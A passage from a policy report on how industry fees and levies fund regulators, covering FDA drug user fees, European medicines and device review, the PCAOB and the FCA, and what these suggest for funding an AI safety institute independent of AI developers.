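These studies suggest that the freedom to choose an overseer does more harm than industry money alone. Garages became more lenient when drivers had more of them to choose from, even though the payer stayed the same. The FDIC was tougher than state supervisors although banks fund it, and many thrifts got stricter supervision when they moved from one fee-funded agency to another. The factory audits are the best evidence against this view, since auditors reported less when the factory paid.

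None of the studies varied only the source of money. None compared fees with general taxation either, because even the Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't depend on yearly appropriations. The results can't show that an institute funded by a levy would be as strict as one funded by taxpayers, but they suggest that a levy-funded institute could be much stricter than an auditor that a developer hires and can replace.

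Much would depend on whether developers could avoid the institute. If a law let them choose between a federal tester and several state ones, all funded by fees, the testers would have the same reason to compete for developers as the OCC had to compete for banks. A single tester would prevent such competition within the country, though a developer might still threaten to move abroad. A fixed total budget would make that threat less worrying, because the remaining developers would have to cover any shortfall.

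Public money could also make the institute less dependent on any one company. Stein and colleagues recommend funding AI safety institutes and outside auditors through a mix of public budgets and industry fees. If taxpayers supplied half of an institute's budget and six developers split the rest equally, losing one developer would reduce its income by about 8 percent, compared with about 17 percent if the six developers split the whole budget.

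## The record of fees in drug and device review

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees that help pay for reviewing their products, much as a levy would pay for an AI institute. Researchers have studied these fees a good deal. In Europe, the medicines agency depends on fees even more than the FDA does, and makers of medical devices choose and pay private reviewers.

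### How American drug fees work

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so each month of review costs the company a month of sales. By the early 1990s the FDA had too few reviewers and a long queue of overdue applications. Drug companies had resisted fees for years, but they accepted the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) in return for promises that the fees would add to the FDA's appropriation instead of replacing it, and that the FDA would aim to meet deadlines for its decisions.

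Lietzan calls part of this bargain a fiction, because the law already required the FDA to decide within 180 days. The FDA now aims to decide most applications within ten months. Companies therefore pay for reviews that are faster than before 1992 but slower than the law requires.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act has two main charges. A company pays an application fee when it asks the FDA to approve a drug, and an annual program fee for each approved product, with a limit of five program fees per application each year. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* gives the current rates.

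| Charge | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application with clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application without clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Annual program fee, per product | $442,213 | $416,857 |

The FDA pools user fees, according to its *Five-Year Financial Plan*, and doesn't match each payment to a service. A formula in the law sets the total for each year, adjusted for inflation and workload. The FDA then sets the rates so that program fees bring in 80 percent of the total and application fees 20 percent. Most PDUFA fee money therefore comes from companies that already have drugs on the market.

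Companies pay the program fee only for approved drugs, but the formula fixes the total in advance, so an extra approval mostly spreads the same sum over more products. This weakens the conflict of interest the FDA would have if each approval brought in more money.

In fiscal year 2025, drug review cost $1.76 billion and fees paid for 77 percent of it, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Fees paid for 7 percent in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). The program now costs more than 100 times CAISI's budget.

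### Waivers and lower rates

A small company pays nothing for its first application. To qualify, it must have fewer than 500 employees, counting those of its affiliates, and no approved drug on the market. The FDA can also waive fees to protect public health or to remove a significant barrier to innovation. Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee regardless of the company's size.

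These exemptions cover a large share of applications. The FDA counted the equivalent of 68 full application fees paid in 2025 and 51 exempted. Of those 51, 39 were for rare diseases and only 10 were for small businesses. In 2022, exemptions outnumbered payments by about 75 to 45. Because total fee revenue is fixed, other companies make up the difference, most of which comes from exemptions unrelated to the applicant's size.

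The FDA granted discretionary waivers worth only two application fees that year. That fits Lietzan's concern that staff who depend on fees may be slow to waive them, although the agency may simply have received few good requests.

Other FDA programs set fees by company size. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists an annual fee of about $1.93 million for a large generic-drug company, $771,000 for a medium one and $193,000 for a small one. The tiers depend on how many approved generics a company owns. A small device maker pays a quarter of the full application fee. Tiers raise fees more gradually than a single threshold does, but a generic company that moves from medium to large still owes an extra $1.16 million a year.

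### The appropriations floor

Once an industry pays, a legislature may be tempted to withdraw its own money. PDUFA therefore lets the FDA collect and spend fees only if three conditions hold each year:

- The FDA's appropriation for salaries and expenses is at least its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation.
- An appropriations act specifies the amount of fees.
- The FDA spends at least as much tax money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation.

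The floors on tax funding are low. In 2025 the first condition required an appropriation of $1.59 billion, and the FDA had $3.52 billion, so Congress could have cut the appropriation by more than half and still met the condition. The third condition required the FDA to spend $288 million of tax money on drug review, and it spent $399 million. The FDA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Summary* proposed an 11.4 percent cut in appropriations alongside a 4 percent rise in fees, and the first condition would not have prevented that cut.

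After inflation, the FDA spent about 39 percent more tax money on drug review in 2025 than in 1997, but fees grew much faster. Requiring taxpayers to supply a minimum share of the budget, such as a third, would have kept the split between taxes and fees steadier. It would also have held the program back whenever Congress refused to pay its part.

The floor can also hurt an agency's other work. When Congress doesn't cover inflation and pay rises, the FDA may have to cut activities outside drug review to keep drug-review spending above the minimum. A similar floor for CAISI could take money from other parts of the Commerce Department.

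Fees have not freed the FDA from annual budget politics either. Before 2010, companies paid $78.9 million more than the appropriations acts had specified, and the FDA still can't spend it. During the government shutdown that began in October 2025, the agency could continue some reviews with fees it had saved, but it couldn't accept new applications that required a fee. The law now requires the FDA to keep a reserve of at least 10 weeks' costs and to lower its fees if the reserve would exceed 14 weeks' costs.

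Fees also don't guarantee staff. The FDA planned to fill 82 of the posts created by the last renewal during 2025 and filled 24, while its balance of unspent fees rose from $297 million to $414 million. The fees didn't prevent the administration from cutting the agency's workforce that year.

### Renewal every five years

PDUFA expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the drug industry negotiate the deadlines and other goals the agency will commit to. Congress has generally accepted the terms unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service, and often treats the bill as must-pass because the FDA relies heavily on the money.

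The current law runs out on 30 September 2027. Ten FDA officials and seven industry representatives, including people from Pfizer, Amgen, Vertex and Bayer, took part in one negotiating session in March 2026 (FDA minutes, 2026). Consumer groups met the FDA separately. At their sixth meeting, in April, officials gave them an overview of the proposed agreement, and the groups raised concerns about transparency and public health (FDA minutes, 2026).

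The industry bargains over penalties and discounts as well as review speed. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that the talks began with a proposed $10 million penalty for companies that first test a drug on people overseas. By April, the companies facing this penalty had helped replace it with a proposed $2 million discount for running those first tests in the United States.

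The FDA published the proposed drug user fee agreement for 2028 to 2032 on 14 August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Hobbs's *Watchdog Wednesday* (2026) calls it the first deal in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before it and to call for less hiring. The government must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that a senior FDA official doesn't expect the November midterm elections to affect the renewal.

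Congress passed the last renewal close to the deadline, in late September 2022, and the FDA then had to plead with companies to pay promptly, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*.

### Faster reviews

Drug reviews are much faster than when PDUFA began. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) reports an average of more than 29 months then and medians today of 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. Comparing an average with a median exaggerates the change, because a few very slow reviews raise an average more than a median. But the Government Accountability Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) compared medians and found a fall from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001 for standard new drugs.

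Some of the drop in approval times after PDUFA might have happened anyway, since they were already falling. Ernst Berndt and colleagues allowed for the earlier trend in *Industry Funding of the FDA* (2005) and found that PDUFA brought a substantial further reduction.

*Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues, addresses a more useful question for AI, which is whether it mattered that industry supplied the money. It found that the FDA approved drugs faster when it had more staff, whether fees or taxes paid for them. Taxes could apparently have paid for the same speed. But Congress had not given the FDA enough money for that before 1992, and the industry's support for fees helped to change this.

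### Safety and the rush before deadlines

Critics worry that dangerous drugs are more likely to be approved when reviews are faster. The Government Accountability Office found little change in the rate of safety withdrawals. Companies withdrew, for safety reasons, 3.1 percent of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5 percent of those approved from 1993 to 2000. But withdrawals are so rare that a moderate effect could easily go undetected in these figures.

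Cassie Frank and colleagues used a broader measure in *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval* (2014). They counted drugs that companies later withdrew or that received a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Over up to 16 years of follow-up, this happened to 26.7% of drugs approved after PDUFA and 21.2% of those approved before it. The fees may not be the cause, because the drugs changed over those decades and the FDA may have become more willing to issue warnings.

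Studies of individual drugs disagree on whether faster FDA review is linked to more harm to patients. Mary Olson, in *The Risk We Bear* (2008), found more reports of serious side effects, hospital stays and deaths for drugs that the FDA had reviewed faster. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang, in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (2008), found no such link after allowing for other differences between drugs. Both studies relied on reports of side effects, which are incomplete and partly reflect how much attention a drug gets.

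The most troubling evidence concerns deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a PDUFA deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, and 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning, compared with drugs approved at other times. There were so few withdrawals that the true figure for them could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

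FDA staff disputed the data, and the journal published a correction. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, followed 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010 and found a smaller effect. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems.

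Drugs approved just before the deadline may have more safety problems because difficult drugs take longer to review, while the FDA approves easy ones early. Downing and colleagues found fewer safety problems after reviews of under 200 days, as this explanation predicts. But Carpenter's comparison group also included drugs approved after their deadlines, which were presumably at least as difficult. A rush to finish probably explains some of the pattern, though nobody knows how much.

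The deadlines also require only a decision, so a reviewer with unresolved doubts can refuse an application even if the applicant has paid the fee. The FDA reports that it approved, in the first round of review, 76 percent of the priority applications and 68 percent of the standard applications filed in fiscal year 2024.

If deadlines cause the harm, replacing fees with taxes would not remove it. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December and at the ends of months, which are not dates that companies negotiated, and that the drugs approved then have more serious side effects. The FDA's fees matter here mainly because companies agreed to pay them in exchange for review deadlines.

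### Weighing faster access against harm

Tomas Philipson and colleagues tried to add up PDUFA's gains and losses in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008). They estimated how much sooner it had brought drugs to market, then used sales to estimate what earlier access was worth to patients and companies. The total was $14 billion to $31 billion, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years at $100,000 each.

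To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies had submitted under the first two versions of PDUFA and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They put the loss from these drugs at 56,000 life-years, which they called an extreme upper bound. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit is two and a half times as large.

The result is a good argument against returning to the slow reviews of the 1980s. It is weaker evidence about fees, because the same number of reviewers paid with tax money might have produced the same gain. The estimate of harm also leaves out side effects of drugs that stayed on the market, and sales are a poor measure of a drug's value when patients and doctors don't know how well it works.

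The calculation does not apply well to AI. Delaying a cancer drug can lead to deaths, and some AI models may also bring life-saving benefits. But a drug that is later withdrawn harms only the people who took it, while testers of frontier models are looking partly for dangers to people who never use them.

### Whether to scrap the fees

Some critics want taxpayers to pay the full cost of FDA review. *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, a newsletter of the consumer group Public Citizen, writes that FDA user fees "are inherently corrupting; they should end." BioCentury's *The case for scrapping user fees* (2025) argues that a temporary fix for a backlog has become permanent and that Congress should ideally pay for all medical product regulation. It concedes that fees are a more predictable source of money than "a fickle Congress".

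Replacing the $1.36 billion of drug fees that the FDA spent in 2025 with tax money would cost each American about $4 a year, so cost is a weak objection to this proposal. The main difficulty is that nobody can commit future Congresses to keep paying. Administrations of both parties have proposed cutting the FDA's tax funding while its fees grew. Citeline's *FDA’s Budget Proposal* describes how President Obama's 2014 budget did this for human drugs.

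Others would keep the fees and change the negotiation. Hayes (2025), in *Yale experts urge reforming*, summarises an article by Therese Ziaks and colleagues at Yale, who would bring patients' and consumers' representatives into the talks with industry. They would also have the FDA publish its responses to comments on the draft agreement. The law called for monthly meetings with the public during the last renewal, but the FDA held only six in more than a year. (Hayes also puts the FDA's 2024 budget at $47 billion, which must be an error. The FDA (2026) gives about $7 billion for its whole 2025 budget, 49 percent of it from fees.)

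Defenders of the fees emphasise staffing and predictability. BIO (2026), the biotechnology trade association, argues that fees add to the FDA's resources and don't change its safety standards. That is true of the legal standards, but a fee agreement can still influence which work gets done. The Congressional Research Service reports that the first version of PDUFA let the FDA spend fees only on work between a company's application and the agency's decision. Later versions also let it spend fees on monitoring drugs after approval, but fees still can't pay for most routine inspections or for reviewing advertisements once a drug is on sale.

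The early restriction is a better example of industry influence than any single approval. The fees paid for the faster decisions companies wanted. Patients also needed someone to watch for side effects after approval, but for years that work had to compete for whatever tax money was left. AI developers might similarly agree to fund quick tests before release but not long investigations of models already in use.

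Ziaks and colleagues have the more practical proposal. Full public funding would remove the industry's bargaining power, but it would expose drug review to the budget cuts that Congress and presidents keep considering. The FDA could keep collecting fees from companies without negotiating with them privately, as the European Medicines Agency does.

### European medicines fees

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gets about nine-tenths of its budget from fees, an even larger share than the FDA's drug program does. EU legislators set the fees by regulation, based on the cost of the work, and the latest version took effect in January 2025. Unlike the FDA's fee program, the regulation doesn't expire every five years, and the EMA doesn't offer performance goals in return for the industry's agreement to pay. EU law has long set the time limit for a review at 210 days, excluding the time companies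 take to answer questions.

The EMA's scientific committee, not the company, appoints two of its members to lead each review. Their national agencies do much of the assessment and receive part of the fee. Smaller companies pay lower fees. The EMA's management board has seats for patients' and doctors' groups but none for industry.

The EMA depends more on fees than the FDA does, but this has not made it faster. In *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (2012), Downing and colleagues found that for drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, the median first review took 303 days at the FDA and 366 at the EMA. The EMA's arrangement shows that an agency can depend on an industry's money without negotiating its goals with that industry, though nobody has shown that the arrangement leads to safer decisions.

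National agencies, rather than the European Medicines Agency, review many of the medicines sold in Europe. For some of these, a company that wants to sell in several countries chooses which agency leads the review. In *Regulating Medicines in Europe* (2000), John Abraham and Graham Lewis described national agencies competing for this work and its fees, much as American bank supervisors compete for banks.

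### Private reviewers of medical devices

In the EU, the maker of a riskier medical device, such as a hip implant, must get a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to check devices. Most notified bodies are private companies. The manufacturer chooses one and pays it, and the certificate lets the manufacturer sell the device throughout the EU.

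| System | Who supplies the money | Who picks the reviewer | Who sets the charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review | Mostly drug companies, partly taxpayers | The FDA | Congress, after the FDA negotiates with industry |
| EMA drug review | Mostly drug companies, partly the EU budget | The EMA's scientific committee | EU legislators |
| Notified bodies for devices | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The notified body |

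The best-known failure of this system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. The court ruled that EU law had imposed no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine business records or test devices, but that a notified body had to investigate if it had evidence that a device might break the rules. A French appeal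 court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

TÜV said that PIP had deceived it, and nobody has shown that TÜV ignored the fraud to keep a client. A public inspector who announced every visit and never looked at the invoices could have missed the fraud too. The PIP case is therefore better evidence for surprise inspections than against having manufacturers pay their inspectors. But a notified body that did more than the law required would have been more expensive and more trouble for manufacturers, who could have chosen another one.

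Broader evidence also favours the American system for devices, in which the FDA makes the decision. Thomas Hwang and colleagues studied 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues* (2016). Of those approved first in Europe, 27 percent later had a safety alert or recall, against 14 percent of those approved first in the United States. After adjustment for other differences, the rate for devices approved first in Europe was 2.9 times as high. The United States also demanded more proof that high-risk devices worked, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap came from who chose and paid the reviewer.

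The EU tightened the rules in 2017 but still had manufacturers pay the notified bodies that review their devices. Notified bodies must now make surprise visits at least once every five years and rotate their auditors. A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and if it withdraws an application before the decision, the notified body must tell the others. This rule against shopping for a reviewer would be easy to copy for AI, and it would be useful even if developers continued to pay their own auditors.

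### What could carry over to AI

Much of PDUFA's financial design would work for an AI institute, including the fixed total, the reserve and the exemptions written into law. An appropriations floor would also be worth having, preferably set as a share of the institute's budget. A floor based on one early year would soon become too low if the institute grew.

The FDA's private negotiation with the companies that pay its fees is not worth copying. The agency's experience suggests that AI developers would use such talks to shape the institute's work, and because there are so few frontier developers, each would have more influence than any one drug company has. Congress could consult developers in public, along with everyone else, and then set the goals itself.

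If an institute has 30 days to test a model, it should be able to report that it ran out of time and list what it didn't test. Otherwise its staff may be tempted to sign off before they finish, just to meet the deadline. An FDA reviewer can at least refuse approval until a company supplies more evidence.

AI oversight lacks the FDA's power to refuse approval. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the FDA's strength comes from controlling entry to the market. Drug companies run expensive trials and hand over the results because they can't sell the drug otherwise. CAISI cannot keep a model off the market, so a levy would have to come with a separate legal duty for developers to give CAISI access to their models.

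The FDA can collect fees easily because a drug company that doesn't pay the application fee doesn't get its review, so it can't sell the drug. An AI developer that ignored a levy would lose nothing unless the law added a penalty, such as fines or interest on the debt. The government should be able to collect from large companies with offices in the country, but the levy would work more like a tax than like the FDA's application fee.

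Approval power also explains why drug companies agreed to pay. They already needed approval and wanted it sooner. Most AI developers have no such reason to support a levy, because they can release a model before outside testing is finished. That could change if the government's pre-release review began to block or delay models. Developers might then offer money for more testers and shorter waits, as drug companies did in 1992, and the government would have to decide how much influence over the tests to give them in return.

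## The record of levies on financial firms

Unlike the FDA, most financial overseers don't approve products, so they charge every firm in a defined class, as an AI levy would. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how British financial firms treat their customers. The Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, studies risks to the financial system. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, regulates American stockbrokers. The table shows how each raises its money.

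| | PCAOB | FCA | Office of Financial Research | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Listed companies, investment funds and brokers | Nearly every authorised financial firm | The largest bank holding companies | Its member brokerage firms |
| Threshold | $75 million in market value for a company | None for the minimum fee | $250 billion in assets | None |
| Formula | Share of all payers' market value | A rate on deposits, premiums, income or funds managed | A rate on assets | Charges on revenue, trades and staff |
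| Annual total | $306 million in 2026 | About £780 million in 2025/26 | Roughly $100 million | Roughly $1.4 billion |
| Who approves the budget | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The FCA's own board, which consults on fees | The Treasury, which sets the rate with a council of regulators | FINRA's own board, though the SEC reviews fee changes |
| If a firm doesn't pay | Interest, and no clean audit opinion | A late charge, interest and possible loss of its licence | Interest and debt collection | Suspension or expulsion |

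### Enron and the creation of the PCAOB

American audit firms used to fund their own overseer. From 1977, the Public Oversight Board supervised a system in which the firms reviewed each other's work. The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* says the board had no legal authority and relied on the firms to cooperate. Its chairman, Bowsher, told the Senate in 2002 that the profession had cut off the board's funding to restrict its activities and later insisted on a cap. The dispute was over the board's plan to check whether firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients. Under a compulsory levy, the firms could not have cut off the funding.

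In late 2001 Enron, then America's seventh-largest company, restated $1 billion in earnings and went bankrupt six weeks later. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. The Houston partners who ran the audit depended heavily on Enron, even though its fees of about $52 million in 2000 were only roughly 0.6 percent of Andersen's annual revenue, too little to count as dependence by the usual test. Accenture's small reliance on Anthropic is therefore less reassuring than the percentage suggests, because the relevant measure may be how much the team inside Anthropic stands to lose.

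Andersen went on to lose all its clients, the penalty that, in DeAngelo's theory, is supposed to keep auditors independent. The risk of that loss had evidently not been enough to make Andersen stand up to Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents, and it closed within months. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

The SEC's *Framework for Enhancing the Quality of Financial Information* (2002) proposed that new private boards oversee auditors, funded by compulsory fees that the profession didn't control. Congress went further after WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted overstating its earnings by $3.8 billion. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 created the PCAOB as a non-profit corporation with legal power to inspect and punish audit firms.

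### How the PCAOB divides its costs

Most of the PCAOB's money comes from the companies whose accounts are checked by the auditors it inspects. The auditors pay only registration and annual fees, so an audit firm that dislikes an inspection can't threaten to withdraw much of the PCAOB's income.

The PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding* divides an annual total among companies and investment funds according to their market value. A company pays *F × m / M*, where *F* is that total, *m* is the company's average market value over the previous calendar year, and *M* is the combined value of all the payers. Investment funds pay only if they are worth more than $500 million, and only a tenth of their value counts in the formula. Brokers divide a separate sum according to their capital.

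In 2026, companies and funds owe a total of $280.3 million. If their combined value under the formula were $70 trillion, each would pay about $4 per million dollars of market value. A company worth $75 million would owe $300, and one worth $3 trillion about $12 million.

A company that crosses the threshold owes a few hundred dollars, so the threshold barely affects anyone's decisions. It mainly saves the PCAOB from sending thousands of tiny invoices. In 2011 the SEC approved raising the threshold from $25 million to $75 million, which cost the larger companies very little.

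Large companies pay most of the levy. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Notifies Public Companies What Oversight Will Cost* reported that the first invoices went to about 8,500 companies and funds in 2003. Nearly 62 percent of them owed $1,000 or less, while the largest 1,000 paid about 87 percent of the total.

A company that pays late owes 6 percent interest. More seriously, its auditor is not allowed to sign a clean audit opinion until the company has paid the fee and the interest, according to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The rules allow one short exception per fee if the company needs the opinion for an official filing or a sale of securities. A listed company can't go long without a clean opinion, so the PCAOB has almost as much power to make companies pay as the FDA has with drug companies.

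An AI law could copy this rule by forbidding evaluators to certify a developer that has not paid the levy. The rule would work only if developers needed the certificate, for example to sell to the government. The PCAOB's formula would be harder to copy because it requires a public share price. A levy that included privately owned developers would have to be based on revenue, computing power or something else that the government can check.

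The PCAOB also collects a fee for the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting standards. Before 2002 the board relied partly on contributions from accounting firms and companies. The danger of such contributions became clear during the Enron hearings, when senators released an Andersen email about whether a possible $500,000 gift from Enron to the organisation behind international accounting standards would bring access to the process. A levy could similarly replace some voluntary support for AI standards.

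### Companies still choose their auditors

The PCAOB's levy pays for oversight of auditors, not for audits. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, each listed company still chooses its auditor and pays it directly, but a publicly supervised inspector oversees the auditors. The act also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of the company's independent directors, banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients, and made the lead partner on each audit step aside after five years.

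Some of the best evidence that such an inspector helps comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. For years, several governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms in their countries, while others allowed it. Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups of auditors in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016). Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, but the result agrees with the evidence from Gujarat that auditors behave better when someone may recheck their work.

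Other studies support the same conclusion. *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (Blocker, 2025) cites research that found inspections drove low-quality firms out of the market for auditing listed companies. Those studies are weaker evidence for the levy because Sarbanes-Oxley changed many rules at once.

Auditors are chosen and paid by their clients, and after two decades of inspection they still often fail to gather enough evidence to support their opinions. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found this failure in 46 percent of the audits they examined. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors choose many of the riskiest ones.

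The PCAOB's funding did not protect it from auditors' personal connections either. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG's staff then rechecked some of that work before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid the SEC $50 million to settle this and a separate case of cheating on training exams. An AI institute would face the same risk if its staff hoped to work for a developer and knew which tests were coming.

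The White House accord lets AI developers choose their own auditors but creates no equivalent of the PCAOB. A fairly small levy could fund one, because rechecking a few audits costs much less than doing all of them. Developers would still choose their auditors, though, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that rechecking audits works better when combined with changing how auditors are chosen.

### The SEC's control of the PCAOB

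The PCAOB doesn't need Congress to vote it money each year, but the SEC must approve its budget. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes the process. In March 2025, the PCAOB sent the SEC an outline of its plans. The SEC replied with guidance, reviewed a preliminary budget, and sent it back with comments in November. The PCAOB adopted its final budget in December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026, three weeks into the year it covered.

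The PCAOB's budget has followed politics. In December 2024, shortly before the Biden administration ended, the SEC approved a budget of $399.7 million for 2025, with a fee of $374.9 million (Bramwell, 2024, *SEC OKs PCAOB Budget for 2025*). A year later the commission had a new chairman, Paul Atkins. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) reports a budget of $362.1 million for 2026 and a fee of $306 million, 18.4 percent lower than the 2025 fee. In November 2026 the PCAOB adopted a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

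Atkins said the fee "functions as a tax", according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). That is fair, since companies can't refuse to pay, and it is a good reason to have someone outside the PCAOB check its spending. The SEC also cut the PCAOB chair's pay by 52 percent and other members' pay by 42 percent, CFO Dive reports. The cuts saved payers very little, because the five salaries had totaled $3.4 million by Blocker's figures, less than 1 percent of the budget.

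The SEC also appoints the board. It removed the chairman in 2021, after President Biden took office, and invited applications for all five seats. In July 2025, under President Trump, the next chair, Erica Williams, told staff that she had been asked to resign. The SEC again invited applications for all five seats before all of them were vacant, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reports that the new leadership planned to close the office that represented investors. Companies paid the levy throughout, so the PCAOB had a steady source of money even as its leadership changed.

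Automatic cuts to federal spending apply to the PCAOB even though taxpayers don't fund it. In 2026 it has to hold back 5.7 percent of its budget, or $20.6 million. It can spend that money the following year, so the rule works more like a delay than a cut.

### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

In May 2024 Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill to abolish the PCAOB and move its work into the SEC. House Republicans later added the proposal to President Trump's tax and spending bill, which passed the House by 215 to 214 in May 2025. The Senate planned to use a special procedure for budget bills that requires only a simple majority but excludes measures with no proper budgetary purpose. In June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that abolishing the PCAOB was such a measure.

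The levy seems to have helped save the PCAOB. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that abolishing it would cut federal spending by $3.2 billion over ten years but would also end $3.3 billion in fees, so the deficit would rise by $100 million. If taxpayers had funded the PCAOB, the same plan would have appeared to save $3.2 billion.

Companies deduct the fee from their taxable profits, so they would pay more tax without it. The budget office expected the extra tax to recover about a quarter of the lost fees, turning the small loss into a saving of roughly $800 million. Blocker writes that this saving was too uncertain and indirect to satisfy the Senate's rules. Opponents also argued that the proposal's real purpose was to change who oversees auditors. Congress could still abolish the PCAOB through an ordinary law, which would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

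Abolition would also have moved the cost of inspecting auditors to taxpayers, as Representative Maxine Waters objected. An AI levy would create a similar obstacle to closing the institute it funded, because closing it would save the government little or nothing.

### British fees and reviews at the firm's expense

The Financial Conduct Authority gets no money from taxpayers. It divides about 42,000 firms into fee blocks by type of business and estimates how much each block costs to regulate. Banks pay according to their deposits, insurers according to their premiums, fund managers according to the money they manage, and financial advisers according to their income. A firm that does several kinds of business pays in several blocks. Small firms pay little more than a minimum fee. An adviser, for instance, pays the variable charge only on income above £100,000.

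Fee blocks limit how far one industry subsidises another. If the FCA spends more on regulating insurers, it can charge insurers more without raising advisers' fees. An AI levy could work the same way, with separate blocks for companies that train frontier models and companies that run other firms' models. But if a block contains only five or six developers, each can see roughly what it pays for and may demand a say in the work.

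Each spring the FCA consults on its fee rates, and its board then sets them. Neither Parliament nor the Treasury has to approve the total. A firm that pays late owes £250 plus interest at 5 percentage points above the Bank of England's rate, and the FCA can eventually withdraw the firm's permission to do business.

Fines could give a regulator funded by levies a financial reason to punish firms. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) may keep only enough of its fines to cover the cost of enforcement, and it uses that money to reduce the fees of firms that were not fined. The rest goes to the Treasury. An AI institute with the power to fine developers would need a similar rule.

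The FCA can also order a "skilled person" review, in which an outside expert examines one firm at that firm's expense. Kalkar and colleagues note that either the FCA or the firm can appoint the reviewer. If the firm does, the FCA must approve its choice. In both cases, the FCA defines the questions and receives the report.

One such review examined how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The consultancy Promontory reported in 2016 that inappropriate treatment had been widespread, even though the bank had to pay for the review. The FCA published only a summary, and a parliamentary committee released the full report in 2018. The case shows that a reviewer can criticise the company paying it, but also that the public may learn little from a critical report unless somebody has the power and the will to publish it.

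The firm under review pays for a skilled-person review whether the firm or the FCA appoints the reviewer, so researchers could use these reviews to separate the effect of who appoints from the effect of who pays. The FCA probably appoints the reviewer itself in the worst cases, and a comparison would have to allow for that. Reviewers have some reason to be lenient under either method, because large consultancies may want other work from the same banks.

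The Hugging Face inquiry would have suited this arrangement. A public body could have chosen the investigators, set their questions and required OpenAI to pay in cash instead of credits. Kalkar and colleagues want something similar for disputed or incomplete AI assessments, with an independent body approving the scope and budget. If the developer pays, the public body also doesn't have to wait for spare money after an accident. But it could order too many reviews because they cost it nothing, so the law should define what justifies one.

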